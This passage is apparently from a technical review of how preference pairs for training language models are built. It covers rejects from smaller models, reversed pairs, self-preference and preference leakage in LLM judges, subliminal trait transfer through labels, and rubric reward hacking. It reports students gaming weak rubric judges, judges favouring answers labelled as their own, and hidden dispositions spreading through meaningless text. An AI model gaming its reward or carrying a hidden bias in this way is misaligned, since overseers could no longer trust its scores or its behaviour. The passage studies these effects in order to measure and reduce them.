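CAPS also led on all four tests with the larger Qwen3-14B. Each figure comes from a single training run, so leads of two or three points could be due to chance, though the 15-point lead in creative writing probably isn't. The two datasets contain different answers to different prompts, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the ratio.

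A better comparison draws every pair from the same pool of answers. On IFBench, Qwen3-8B scored 29.67 with random pairs, 31.67 with the blind judge alone, 31.00 with the criterion judge alone, and 35.00 with the full method. On a test of Chinese legal practice, the untrained model scored 41.29. Random pairs lowered the score to 33.39, while the full method raised it to 47.89. Legal answers can sound equally fluent while applying different statutes, so random selection often makes the answer with the wrong law the preferred one.

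Wang and colleagues then switched off both the prompt test and the attribution ratio. The score fell to 28.67 on IFBench and 46.21 on the legal test. The two filters therefore account for about two thirds of the gain in instruction following but a quarter of the gain in law, where the criteria are already specific.

Both judges are the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with different instructions. If DeepSeek-V3.2 favors confident prose, that bias will affect both scores and won't show up in the ratio. Three other models gave similar rankings when used as the blind judge, but they were tested on only 50 pairs. The method is also expensive. For medical questions, producing roughly 2,000 pairs took about 5.4 million judge calls and cost an estimated $1,600 to $1,900. That is over 80 cents a pair, more than Lee and colleagues' estimate for a human label.

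### Rejected answers from smaller models

Critique and revision uses the student's own draft as the rejected answer, but the rejected answer can come from anywhere. Several experiments suggest that a weaker model is a good source.

Geng and colleagues took both answers from weak models. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, with no judge comparing them. Geng and colleagues used these pairs to train the 8-billion-parameter model behind Tülu 3, an openly documented assistant. Tülu 3's developers had used models of up to about 70 billion parameters to write answers and paid around $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. The model trained on the weak models' answers matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks.

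This is called delta learning, because the student learns from the difference (the delta) between two answers, even when it could write something better than either. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score rose by 0.4 points when it was trained to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model in the same family, and fell by 0.7 when the labels were reversed. The chosen answers can't be much worse than the student's own, but above that threshold, the size of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers mattered most.

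Nothing controls how the two answers in these pairs differ, so it is a little surprising that the pairs work. One likely reason is that both models come from the same family. The models share much of their training and probably much of their style, so quality is one of the more consistent differences between them.

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied only which model wrote the rejected answer. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, first to imitate correct programs by GPT-4o and then with DPO on about 24,000 new problems. The chosen answer was always a GPT-4o program that passed every test, and the rejected answer was always a program that failed at least one.

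In all 18 combinations of student and smaller model, the student did better when trained on the smaller model's rejects than on its own failures. Cai and colleagues also trained a 14B student on different mixes of rejects from the original 14B model and a 1B Llama model. The student solved 59.73% of new problems when all the rejects came from the 14B model. This rose to 63.28% as the Llama model's rejects replaced them. In mathematics, the student scored 1.9 points higher with rejects from a 3B model than with the 14B model's own. Running the smaller models also took 50% to 99% less computation.

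### Why near misses may teach little

A student model trained to imitate GPT-4o gets most of a program right even when the program fails. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list `xs`. In Python, the correct answer is `max(xs)`. A near miss is `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only when every number is negative. A cruder mistake is `min(xs)`, which returns the smallest number.

DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected answer, including the parts that were right. Most of the near miss also appears in the correct program, whose probability DPO raises, so the two effects largely cancel and leave only the stray zero to learn from. When the rejected answer is `min(xs)`, the two answers differ on the main point of the task. The student also already assigns high probability to its own near misses, so pushing them down risks disturbing good code that resembles them.

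Cai and colleagues tested this by varying the rejected programs while keeping the model that wrote them fixed. The model wrote eight programs for each problem, and the researchers picked either one that was likely under the student model or one that was unlikely. They kept only problems where the candidates passed the same share of tests and were nearly the same length. When a 1.5B model wrote the programs, the student scored 63.14% with unlikely rejects and 61.88% with likely ones. The difference is modest, but unlikely rejects did better with every program-writing model they tried.

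Some of the benefit doesn't come from learning to avoid particular mistakes. When Cai and colleagues attached rejects to the wrong problems, the students still did better than with meaningless text of the same length, by up to 1.28 points. The rejects beat meaningless text by up to 0.73 points even after they shuffled the words of each program, which left no recognizable bug to avoid. For most students, meaningless text added little beyond the gain from further imitation of the correct programs. A useful reject apparently has to look like an attempt at this kind of task, but it doesn't have to be one the student was likely to make.

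### Code, mathematics and open-ended text

CLAIR keeps the two answers close together, while Cai and colleagues get better results when the rejected answer differs more from the chosen one. The kind of task probably explains part of the conflict. In the programming data, tests confirm that every chosen program works and every rejected one fails, so the chosen program is at least correct, whatever else separates the two. The final evaluation also runs the student model's programs, so sounding like GPT-4o doesn't raise the score. Open-ended text has neither safeguard, so if distant pairs teach the student to write at length or flatter the user, nothing in the data corrects this, and a judge may reward it.

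But students don't seem to learn mainly from correctness, even where a program can check it. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes an experiment with 3,500 mathematics problems and four kinds of pair: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. All four improved the student, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. With gains this small, some of the improvement may come from the extra training. Still, a student that learned mainly from correctness should have got worse after training on the wrong-over-right pairs.

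The training recipes also differ, which could matter as much as the task. Cai and colleagues trained their student models to imitate GPT-4o before using any preference pairs, so the models had little left to learn from its style. The CLAIR experiments did not include this step. Cai and colleagues also used plain DPO, and CLAIR's close pairs produced almost no gain with that method. Both sets of results therefore indicate that DPO works poorly on close pairs, and the evidence for minimal contrast comes from training with APO-zero.

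None of these experiments compared near and distant rejects on both code and open-ended writing with the same student. Until one does, it makes sense to choose by task. For code and mathematics, failed attempts by a smaller model take little compute to generate and seem to work best. For tone, honesty or helpfulness, where surface features are easily mistaken for quality, a narrow revision of the student's own draft is safer, provided the loss keeps the chosen answer's probability from falling.

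### Shortcuts from mixed-model pairs

Preference pairs whose two answers differ widely can fail badly in safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to resist harmful requests, using the same 10,000 prompts each time. For some pairs, the model being trained wrote several answers and a reward model picked the best and worst. For others, the chosen answer came from GPT-4o or a larger open model, and the rejected one came from the model being trained. For a further set, a reward model picked the pair from answers written by up to 11 models.

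They then tried to make each model comply with harmful requests. Students trained only on their own answers resisted best. Those trained on the pools did worse, and those trained to prefer a stronger model's answer to their own did worst. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* summarises the effect as a rise in successful attacks from 12% to 51%.

This is probably because the student used easy cues to learn to sound like GPT-4o, after which training no longer pushed it to learn which requests to refuse. With GPT-4o's answers as chosen and the student's as rejected, the loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps. It fell slowly when both answers came from the student. A simple linear classifier could also use such cues to tell GPT-4o's answers from the student's by a wide margin.

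Shortcuts may not be the whole explanation. A reward model that picks between the student's own answers compares them for safety, but when GPT-4o's answer wins automatically, nobody checks that it is safer. If both answers refuse the request, the pair can teach only style. The safety test was also small, with 100 harmful requests per model, and GPT-4o judged success.

When Wang and colleagues used general prompts instead of safety prompts, the source of the answers changed each model's average score on five tests of knowledge and common sense by at most about two percentage points. But these tests are multiple-choice, so they would hardly detect a change in how a model writes.

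Before training the student, anyone can check the pairs by training a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers without the prompt, then testing it on pairs it hasn't seen. High accuracy doesn't prove there is a shortcut, because legitimate differences, such as refusing versus complying, are also easy to detect. The check therefore has to identify which features the classifier relies on. If length, bullet points or stock phrases are enough to separate the answers, the student can use them too. A training loss that collapses in the first few steps is a similar warning.

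### Reversing the pair

Some answers are wrong only for a particular prompt. If someone asks for exactly two bullet points and the student writes three good ones, the answer should lose to a corrected version. But the training loss penalizes everything about the answer, so the student may learn that such answers are bad in general. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second pair that shows where the failed answer would be right.

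The student is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the teacher is Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the first pair, the teacher gives a hint about what went wrong, and the student rewrites its own answer, which keeps the teacher's prose out of the chosen answer. The pair is used only if the new version meets every requirement.

For the second pair, the teacher writes a new prompt that the failed answer satisfies, such as a request for three bullet points. Under this prompt, the failed answer is chosen and the correction is rejected. The teacher must first confirm that the failed answer is true, safe and complete, so answers with factual errors or broken reasoning can't be used. The 2,000 starting prompts produced 1,443 ordinary pairs and 282 reversed ones.

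Reversal counters confounds because the same two answers appear in two pairs with opposite labels. A student that always prefers the longer answer gets one pair right and the other wrong, and it can get both right only by using the prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested the students on 146 new pairs of this kind, checking which answer training had made relatively more likely. Under the original prompt, students trained with and without reversed pairs both favoured the correction almost every time. Under the new prompt, where the failed answer should win, the student trained only on ordinary pairs favoured that answer 6.8% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the student also trained on reversed pairs. Adding 282 copies of ordinary pairs instead of reversed pairs made no difference. Reversing the broken requirements mechanically, without checking what the answer had achieved, gave only 32.9%.

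The new prompts came from a model, so the researchers asked people to check 200 of them. A majority of annotators agreed with the reversed label in 99% of cases.

The effects on ordinary use were smaller but consistent. On a multilingual test with three turns of conversation, training on ordinary pairs alone lowered the third-turn score from 69.45 to 66.14, while training with reversed pairs raised it to 70.48. Ordinary pairs also lengthened the student's average answer on IFBench from 1,584 tokens to 5,920, perhaps because writing more is one way to cover every requirement. With reversed pairs, the average was 2,565.

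Adding more reversed pairs doesn't always help. When there were 30% as many reversed pairs as ordinary ones, instead of about 20%, the IFBench score fell below the score from training with no reversed pairs. The method also covers only mistakes that would be acceptable in response to some other honest request. No truthful prompt makes it correct to say that the Moon landing took place in 1968, so a factual error still needs an ordinary pair, with a correction that changes as little else as possible.

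## Bias towards the judge's own and related models' answers

A judge may have written one of the answers it compares, as when a teacher compares its own revision with a student's draft, or when a judge rates a pool of several models' answers that includes its own. If the judge favours its own writing, it will wrongly prefer its own answer in some pairs, and the student will learn to write like the judge. This bias has much less effect when a student judges two of its own samples, because it wrote both.

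Self-preference is the part of a judge's preference for its own answers that their quality doesn't explain. A strong model often prefers its own answers because they are better. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 prompts and picks its own 62 times. Independent raters who don't know which model wrote each answer pick the judge's answers 50 times. The judge's self-preference is then 12 percentage points. If the raters had picked the judge's answers 65 times, its self-preference would be −3 points, meaning that it slightly undervalued its own answers.

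Those 12 points are also uncertain. If the judge and the raters disagree on 26 of the 100 prompts, the margin of error is about 10 points. With 1,000 prompts and the same rate of disagreement, the margin is about 3 points.

### The DBG score and its gold judge

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, built this correction into a measure called the DBG score, the difference between the biased judge and a "gold" judge. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and the other model's, and *b* the extra credit that the judge gives its own. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score is

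$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big]$$

where 𝔼 means the average over prompts. The first term is how often the judge picks its own answer, and the second is how often an unbiased judge would pick it. If the two answers are equally good, a *b* of 0.49 gives the 62% in the example and a DBG score of 12 points. If the judge's own answer is better by 2, the same *b* only raises its share from 88% to 92%. The score therefore depends on the opponent as well as on the bias, and scores against different opponents aren't strictly comparable.

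The correction can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct picked its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while the gold judge picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Without the gold judge, the comparison would suggest mild favouritism by Qwen, because the Llama model, judging the same pairs, picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time.

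The gold judge is a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On 100 pairs of Llama answers, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. Many of the disagreements cancelled out, so the gold judge gave the larger Llama model a win rate of 66%, close to the human figure of 63%. But that three-point gap is as large as some of the biases the score is supposed to detect. The score also misses any preference that the gold judge shares with the judge under test, because the subtraction cancels it out.

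The DBG score also doesn't separate favouritism from poor judgment. Chen and colleagues report that larger models are less biased, with DBG scores of 41.7 points for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 2.1 for a 14-billion-parameter one, both compared with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But a judge that picks at random picks its own answer half the time. If its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, it scores 42 without favouring itself.

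Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by using only pairs of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 models from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. The researchers measured how much more often a judge picked its own answer in these pairs than its choices between other models' answers would predict. They first excluded any judge that picked the better answer in fewer than 80% of obvious cases.

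They found that stronger models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased, which conflicts with the trend in the DBG scores. But their "equal" pairs are only roughly equal. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer typically differed by 0.38 points, which is more than the 0.25-point threshold between equal and unequal pairs. In a test on deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the classification 79.8% of the time.

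### Why judges favour their own answers

Two explanations for this bias, self-recognition and familiarity, date from 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked models whether they had written a given text, and found that models better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri instead proposed that a judge favours text with low perplexity, meaning text it can easily predict, which usually includes its own answers. If so, the judge would also favour answers from other sources that read like its own.

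Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models have changed and Chen and colleagues list the recognition study among those whose measure did not separate bias from quality. Newer evidence supports parts of both explanations. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that self-preference was associated with a judge's ability to recognise its own answers and with the length of those answers, but less strongly with perplexity.

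A judge can favour an answer without recognising its origin. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave judges answers written by student models that had learned from those judges. The judges were no better than chance at identifying their own students' answers, yet they often favoured them. A small trained classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The answers evidently carried traces of the teacher, such as its formatting and phrasing, and these may sway a judge that can't identify their source.

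Chen and colleagues tested the role of style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style before judging. The DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4, when both answers were in an "attractive" style. The score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 8.4 to 5.9 when both were in a humorous style. Style seems to account for roughly a third to three fifths of the bias in these models, and the rest may come from content.

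They also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of conversations, and the resulting models had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1. The paper gives the scores of the comparison versions as 6.1 and 7.6 in one place and 10.5 and 2.1 in another, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Models trained on the same data also write more alike, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of training from that of style.

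### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

It is hard to separate style from quality when models judge prose. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) avoided this problem by giving the judges no generated prose. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200, and did so 30 times. Every idea was a ready-made sentence, so the sets did not reflect the models' writing styles. The models still had distinct selection habits, and a simple classifier identified which model had chosen a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

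The same ten models then rated all 300 sets from 1 to 7 without being told which model had chosen each one. Seven gave their own sets a higher average rating than the other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best. After correcting for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, average self-preference was only 0.003 points.

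That figure leaves out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost every set one of two adjacent scores. With them included, the estimate is 0.18. An analysis that let the bias differ from judge to judge found no significant average bias across all ten, but large differences between them. Some judges may therefore favour themselves while others mark themselves down, leaving an average near zero. Chae and colleagues also cite Roytburg and colleagues, who earlier in 2026 attributed about 90% of measured self-preference to judges being unsure which answer is better.

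Telling a judge whose work it was rating had a much clearer effect. For each judge, the researchers paired sets it had rated almost equally and showed each set with one of two labels, "your own selection" or "another language model". Half of the labels were false. A set scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, regardless of who had chosen it, and all ten judges favoured sets labelled as their own. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised the scores of sets labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered the scores of sets labelled as another model's.

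The effect was smaller when the judges rated research proposals that another model had rewritten in a common style. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

This is another reason to hide from the judge which answer is the revision. A developer can reveal it by accident, for instance by asking for a verdict in the same conversation where the model wrote the revision, so it is safer to ask in a new one.

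### Self-preference under rubrics

A rubric seems to leave less room for favouritism, because the judge only has to say whether an answer meets a criterion such as "no commas". In April 2026, Pombal and colleagues tested this with 12 models that both wrote answers and judged them. They used two benchmarks on which a program can determine the correct verdict. IFEval has 541 prompts with checkable instructions. They also used 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with 5,685 tests, and the judge had to say whether a given program would pass each test.

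They take only the criteria that an answer really fails and measure how often the judge passes them anyway. They then divide this rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table gives the ratios for six of the judges, along with those for HealthBench, a medical benchmark described below.

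| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was clearly more than chance only for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B. The evidence from LiveCodeBench is stronger, and GPT-5's ratio of 20 stands out. It is so high partly because GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly. When a judge rarely passes other models' failures, the ratio's denominator is tiny, so even a modest rate of passing its own failures produces a large ratio.

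GPT-5's own failures may also be harder to spot because it writes better programs. To check, the researchers grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges were right about them. GPT-5's ratio was still 13.7 and 14.7 in the two hardest groups and 7.4 in the next, so difficulty can't explain most of the ratio. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5 misreads a problem the same way when writing a program and when judging one. That wouldn't be favouritism, but a preference label based on the verdict would be just as wrong.

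HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations, with grading criteria that people wrote and no program can check. The researchers used a majority vote of five judges as the reference. Compared with how it scored other models, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Several criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and criteria that deduct points, produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy or following instructions. These figures probably understate the bias because the reference panel included a model from every family in the test.

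Splitting a judgment into criteria can reduce self-preference but doesn't remove it. On IFEval, the bias was much worse when a judge compared two answers directly than when it checked criteria one by one, but checking criteria was no better than asking for one overall score per answer. This comparison excluded GPT-5 and the Claude models because of the cost. Yang and colleagues also report that self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% when judges compared answers on separate dimensions instead of overall.

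### Preference leakage

A judge can also be biased towards answers it didn't write, such as those from a student model trained on data from the judge or a related model. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. They distinguish three relationships between the judge and the model that generated the data: the two are the same model, one descends from the other through fine-tuning or training on its output, or they belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

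In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, each to imitate one of these three teachers. Finally, the teachers judged these student models against one another on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

Their leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher judges with its average win rate across the two teachers. Suppose two students each win 62% of comparisons when their own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does. Each student's average is 50%, and 62 is 24% above 50, so the score is 24%. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the actual score was 23.6%. The researchers then varied the relationship between these teachers and the judges.

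| Relationship of judge to data generator | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Generator trained on the judge's output, same prompts | 19.3 |
| Generator trained on the judge's output, new prompts | 22.3 |
| Same family, same series | 8.9 |
| Same family, older series | 2.8 |

The bias grew with the share of synthetic data in the training mix, and the researchers found no safe threshold. It was weakest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger for writing and programming.

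The score measures disagreement between two judges but doesn't show which one is right. It was close to zero between the students of GPT-4o and Llama (−0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen), and every large score involved Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may simply favour similar answers. But a later test in the same paper used comparisons that people had labelled, in which one answer came from a student of the GPT family, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing the student's answer was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it, which shows a bias relative to people's preferences.

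Leakage can mislead anyone who compares ways of making pairs. Suppose a developer builds one dataset with a GPT teacher and another with a Gemini teacher, trains a student on each, and has a GPT judge compare the students. The first student has learned habits that the judge scores highly, so its dataset looks better even if people would see no difference. Leakage also inflates the measured gain when a trained student is compared with its untrained version, which lacks those habits. Open Character Training has this problem because the teacher also judged the students.

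How much leakage preference pairs cause probably depends on who wrote the answers. When Li and colleagues trained with DPO instead of imitation, the leakage score dropped from 23.6% to 5.2%. They credit the training method, but the teachers' role also changed, from writing the answers to only choosing between existing ones. The 5.2% is therefore a fair guide to pairs that a judge only labels. The experiment didn't include pairs in which a teacher writes or revises the chosen answer, and those could cause considerably more leakage.

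### Traits that pass through labels

Labels can also pass on preferences that have nothing to do with the visible text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (March 2026) had a student model, Qwen 2.5 7B, continue sequences of numbers, with five attempts per prompt. The judge was another copy of the same model, told that it loved cats and thought about them all the time. Other runs replaced cats with lions or pandas.

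The researchers scored each sequence by how much the cat instruction raised the probability the judge gave it, instead of having the judge choose in the ordinary way. They used the sequence with the largest increase as the chosen answer and the one with the smallest as the rejected answer. They trained one student on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed, then asked both for their favourite animal in various multiple-choice questions.

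When the judge's animal was the cat, the student trained on the original labels gave it a higher probability than the other student did on 82% of the questions. The figure was 96% for lions and 52% for pandas, which is no better than chance. So a preference for an animal could pass from judge to student through pairs of number sequences that never mention an animal, but not reliably.

The effect didn't appear as expected when the judge worked more like an ordinary one, reading two sequences and naming the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". With a judge whose love of the animal came only from its instructions, the figures were 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. The researchers read this as a sign that such a judge doesn't transmit its preference. But the labels did have some effect, since 0% means that the student with reversed labels favoured cats more on every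 question, the opposite of what the judge's preference would predict. When the judge's weights also carried the preference, the figure rose to 84% for lions and 62% for pandas but was only 2% for cats.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) extended the question to reinforcement learning. The students, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student that had been instructed or further trained to favour one animal, and the reward was the probability it gave to the student's list. Every run had a counterpart with the same starting point but a judge that favoured a different animal, so that changes that occurred under both judges cancelled out.

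The researchers combined two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, and excluded two of the 48 combinations. They found transfer in 17 of the remaining 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, always towards the judge's animal. The transfer disappeared in both combinations where they tested removing only the part of the reward that differed between the twin judges. In two combinations, the transfer was about the same when they replaced the scores with rankings, which matters because preference pairs record only an order.

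The effects were small, changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% on average. The researchers also checked the student's freely written answers in 12 combinations. Its choice moved towards the judge's animal in two of them, which could be chance given the number of tests.

They also traced part of the signal to ordinary features of the lists. With invented words, the judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, the judges leaned towards larger or smaller ones, and this tendency mostly remained when they were told to hate the animal. Naming the animal in the instructions apparently mattered more than the attitude expressed towards it.

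These toy preferences generalise to some extent. Kim and Choi ran 12 combinations with judges told to like rude, harsh or persuasive answers, in which the students still wrote only words or numbers. By the end of training, four students had moved towards the judge's trait and two had moved away from it. A judge's hidden disposition can therefore affect a student through meaningless text, but not in a predictable direction.

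All of these results come from small models and from text with no quality to judge. The positive results also depend on labelling pairs by the probability that a judge gives to a whole answer, which few developers do. When a judge reads real answers, a bias towards rudeness would do more damage by making it choose rude answers than by the subliminal route, but a person reading the pairs could see those choices. The subliminal route matters mainly because reading the pairs would not reveal it.

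### Remedies and their measured effect

Using a judge from a different family than the models that wrote the answers takes little extra effort, and reasonable but indirect evidence supports it. In Kim and Choi's experiments, no single combination showed transfer when the judge came from the other family. Transfer also wasn't detectable with larger judges from the student's own family, so avoiding it seems to depend on the judge being a different model from the student.

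In the leakage experiment, the bias shrank from 23.6% to 2.8% with judges from an older series. But those judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also weaker, which could explain some of the drop, since a judge that guesses at random would get a leakage score of zero. Using a judge from a different company doesn't guarantee independence either, because many models are trained on other companies' output. Ideally, the teacher, the judge that labels the pairs and the judge that evaluates the student should come from three different families.

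Using several judges works better than using one. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of the largest model from each of five families. The vote was at least as accurate as the individual judges and showed less self-preference, though still some. Most of the benefit came from including good judges, and a smaller part came from the variety of families. When labelling pairs, a developer can also leave out the vote of any judge related to the model that wrote either answer.

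Rewriting answers in a common style has had mixed results. It lowered the DBG scores above, and in the leakage experiment it cut the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%. But paraphrasing did not reduce GPT-4's bias on the comparisons that people had labelled. Li and colleagues tried five remedies on those comparisons and measured the difference between the two error rates, where zero means no bias.

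| Remedy | Difference between error rates (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning or instruction in the prompt | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration was the only method that helped much. It estimates the judge's bias from a separate set of examples and adjusts the judge's scores to correct for it. If a developer rewrites answers for the judge, the student model should still train on the originals, because otherwise it learns the rewriter's style.

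*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects a group of judges at once without human labels. A small neural network compares the two answers with the answer the judge itself would give, which is a clue to self-preference. It then adjusts how much the comparison counts and replaces the win or loss with a soft label. The researchers trained the network to bring each judge's ranking of the models closer to the consensus.

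Before the correction, the scores that judges gave their own models ranged from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' average. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above. The judges' average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. However, the method may make an unusually good judge worse, because it pulls that judge towards the group too. Like other methods that reward agreement, it can also spread a bias that most of the judges share.

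## Answers that match the rubric without being better

An answer can score well on a rubric and still be worse than the answer it beats. The cause may be judge error, where the judge misapplies a good criterion and gives credit the answer hasn't earned, or rubric omission, where the judge applies every criterion correctly but the rubric leaves out something that matters. A stronger judge makes fewer errors but doesn't fix omissions in the rubric.

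### A worked example

Suppose someone asks what to do about a tick on their leg. The rubric has three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and an answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it passes, divided by 10.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the reader to pull the tick out with tweezers and to watch for a rash over the next few weeks | 5 | Tweezers only | Both |
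| Tells the reader to clean the bite | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns against smothering the tick in petroleum jelly | 2 | Yes | No |

A strict judge fails A on the first criterion, so A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.8. A lenient judge passes A on that criterion because it covers removal well. A now scores 1.0, B still scores 0.8, and A becomes the chosen answer even though it lacks the rash warning. Shallow rubric matching means giving credit because an answer appears to meet a criterion, as the lenient judge does here.

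Now suppose answer C fully meets all three criteria, then adds that Lyme disease, which ticks can carry, always clears up without treatment. That is false and dangerous, but no criterion covers it. Even the strictest judge gives C a score of 1.0, so C beats B.

### What a weak judge lets through

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, measured both faults in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. A judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted share of criteria met became the model's reward. For each subject, they trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same.

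They had tested several candidates on answers from the untrained student and picked these two as a weak and a strong judge. They compared each candidate's verdicts with the majority vote of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the two judges they used and the worst candidate. The last two columns give the share of all criteria that the judge passed but the panel's majority did not.

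| Judge | Agreement, medicine (%) | Agreement, science (%) | Wrongly passed, medicine (%) | Wrongly passed, science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 |

All three judges wrongly passed more criteria than they wrongly failed. A student model trained on their scores therefore has many chances to earn credit for criteria its answers don't meet.

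The researchers tested each student on 300 new questions every 25 training steps. They looked at the criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed 25 steps earlier, and counted a pass as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these new passes that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Students with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

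The rising share alone doesn't prove that the students were exploiting the judge, because once real learning slows, chance changes in the answers and verdicts make up more of the new passes. But results on the medical benchmark HealthBench also suggest exploitation. The medical student trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B had reached 0.316 by step 450.

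The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. The panel's members scored 79 to 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so the panel may have been wrong to reject some of the credit that model gave. GPT-4o-mini matched them less well, so the finding about it is more reliable.

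GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising until the end of training or very near it, so they couldn't be used to detect when the panel's scores peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a check that needs no panel. The student writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the developer then measures how much less probable those answers are under the student model when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the student learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. When GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked.

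### How judges give undeserved credit

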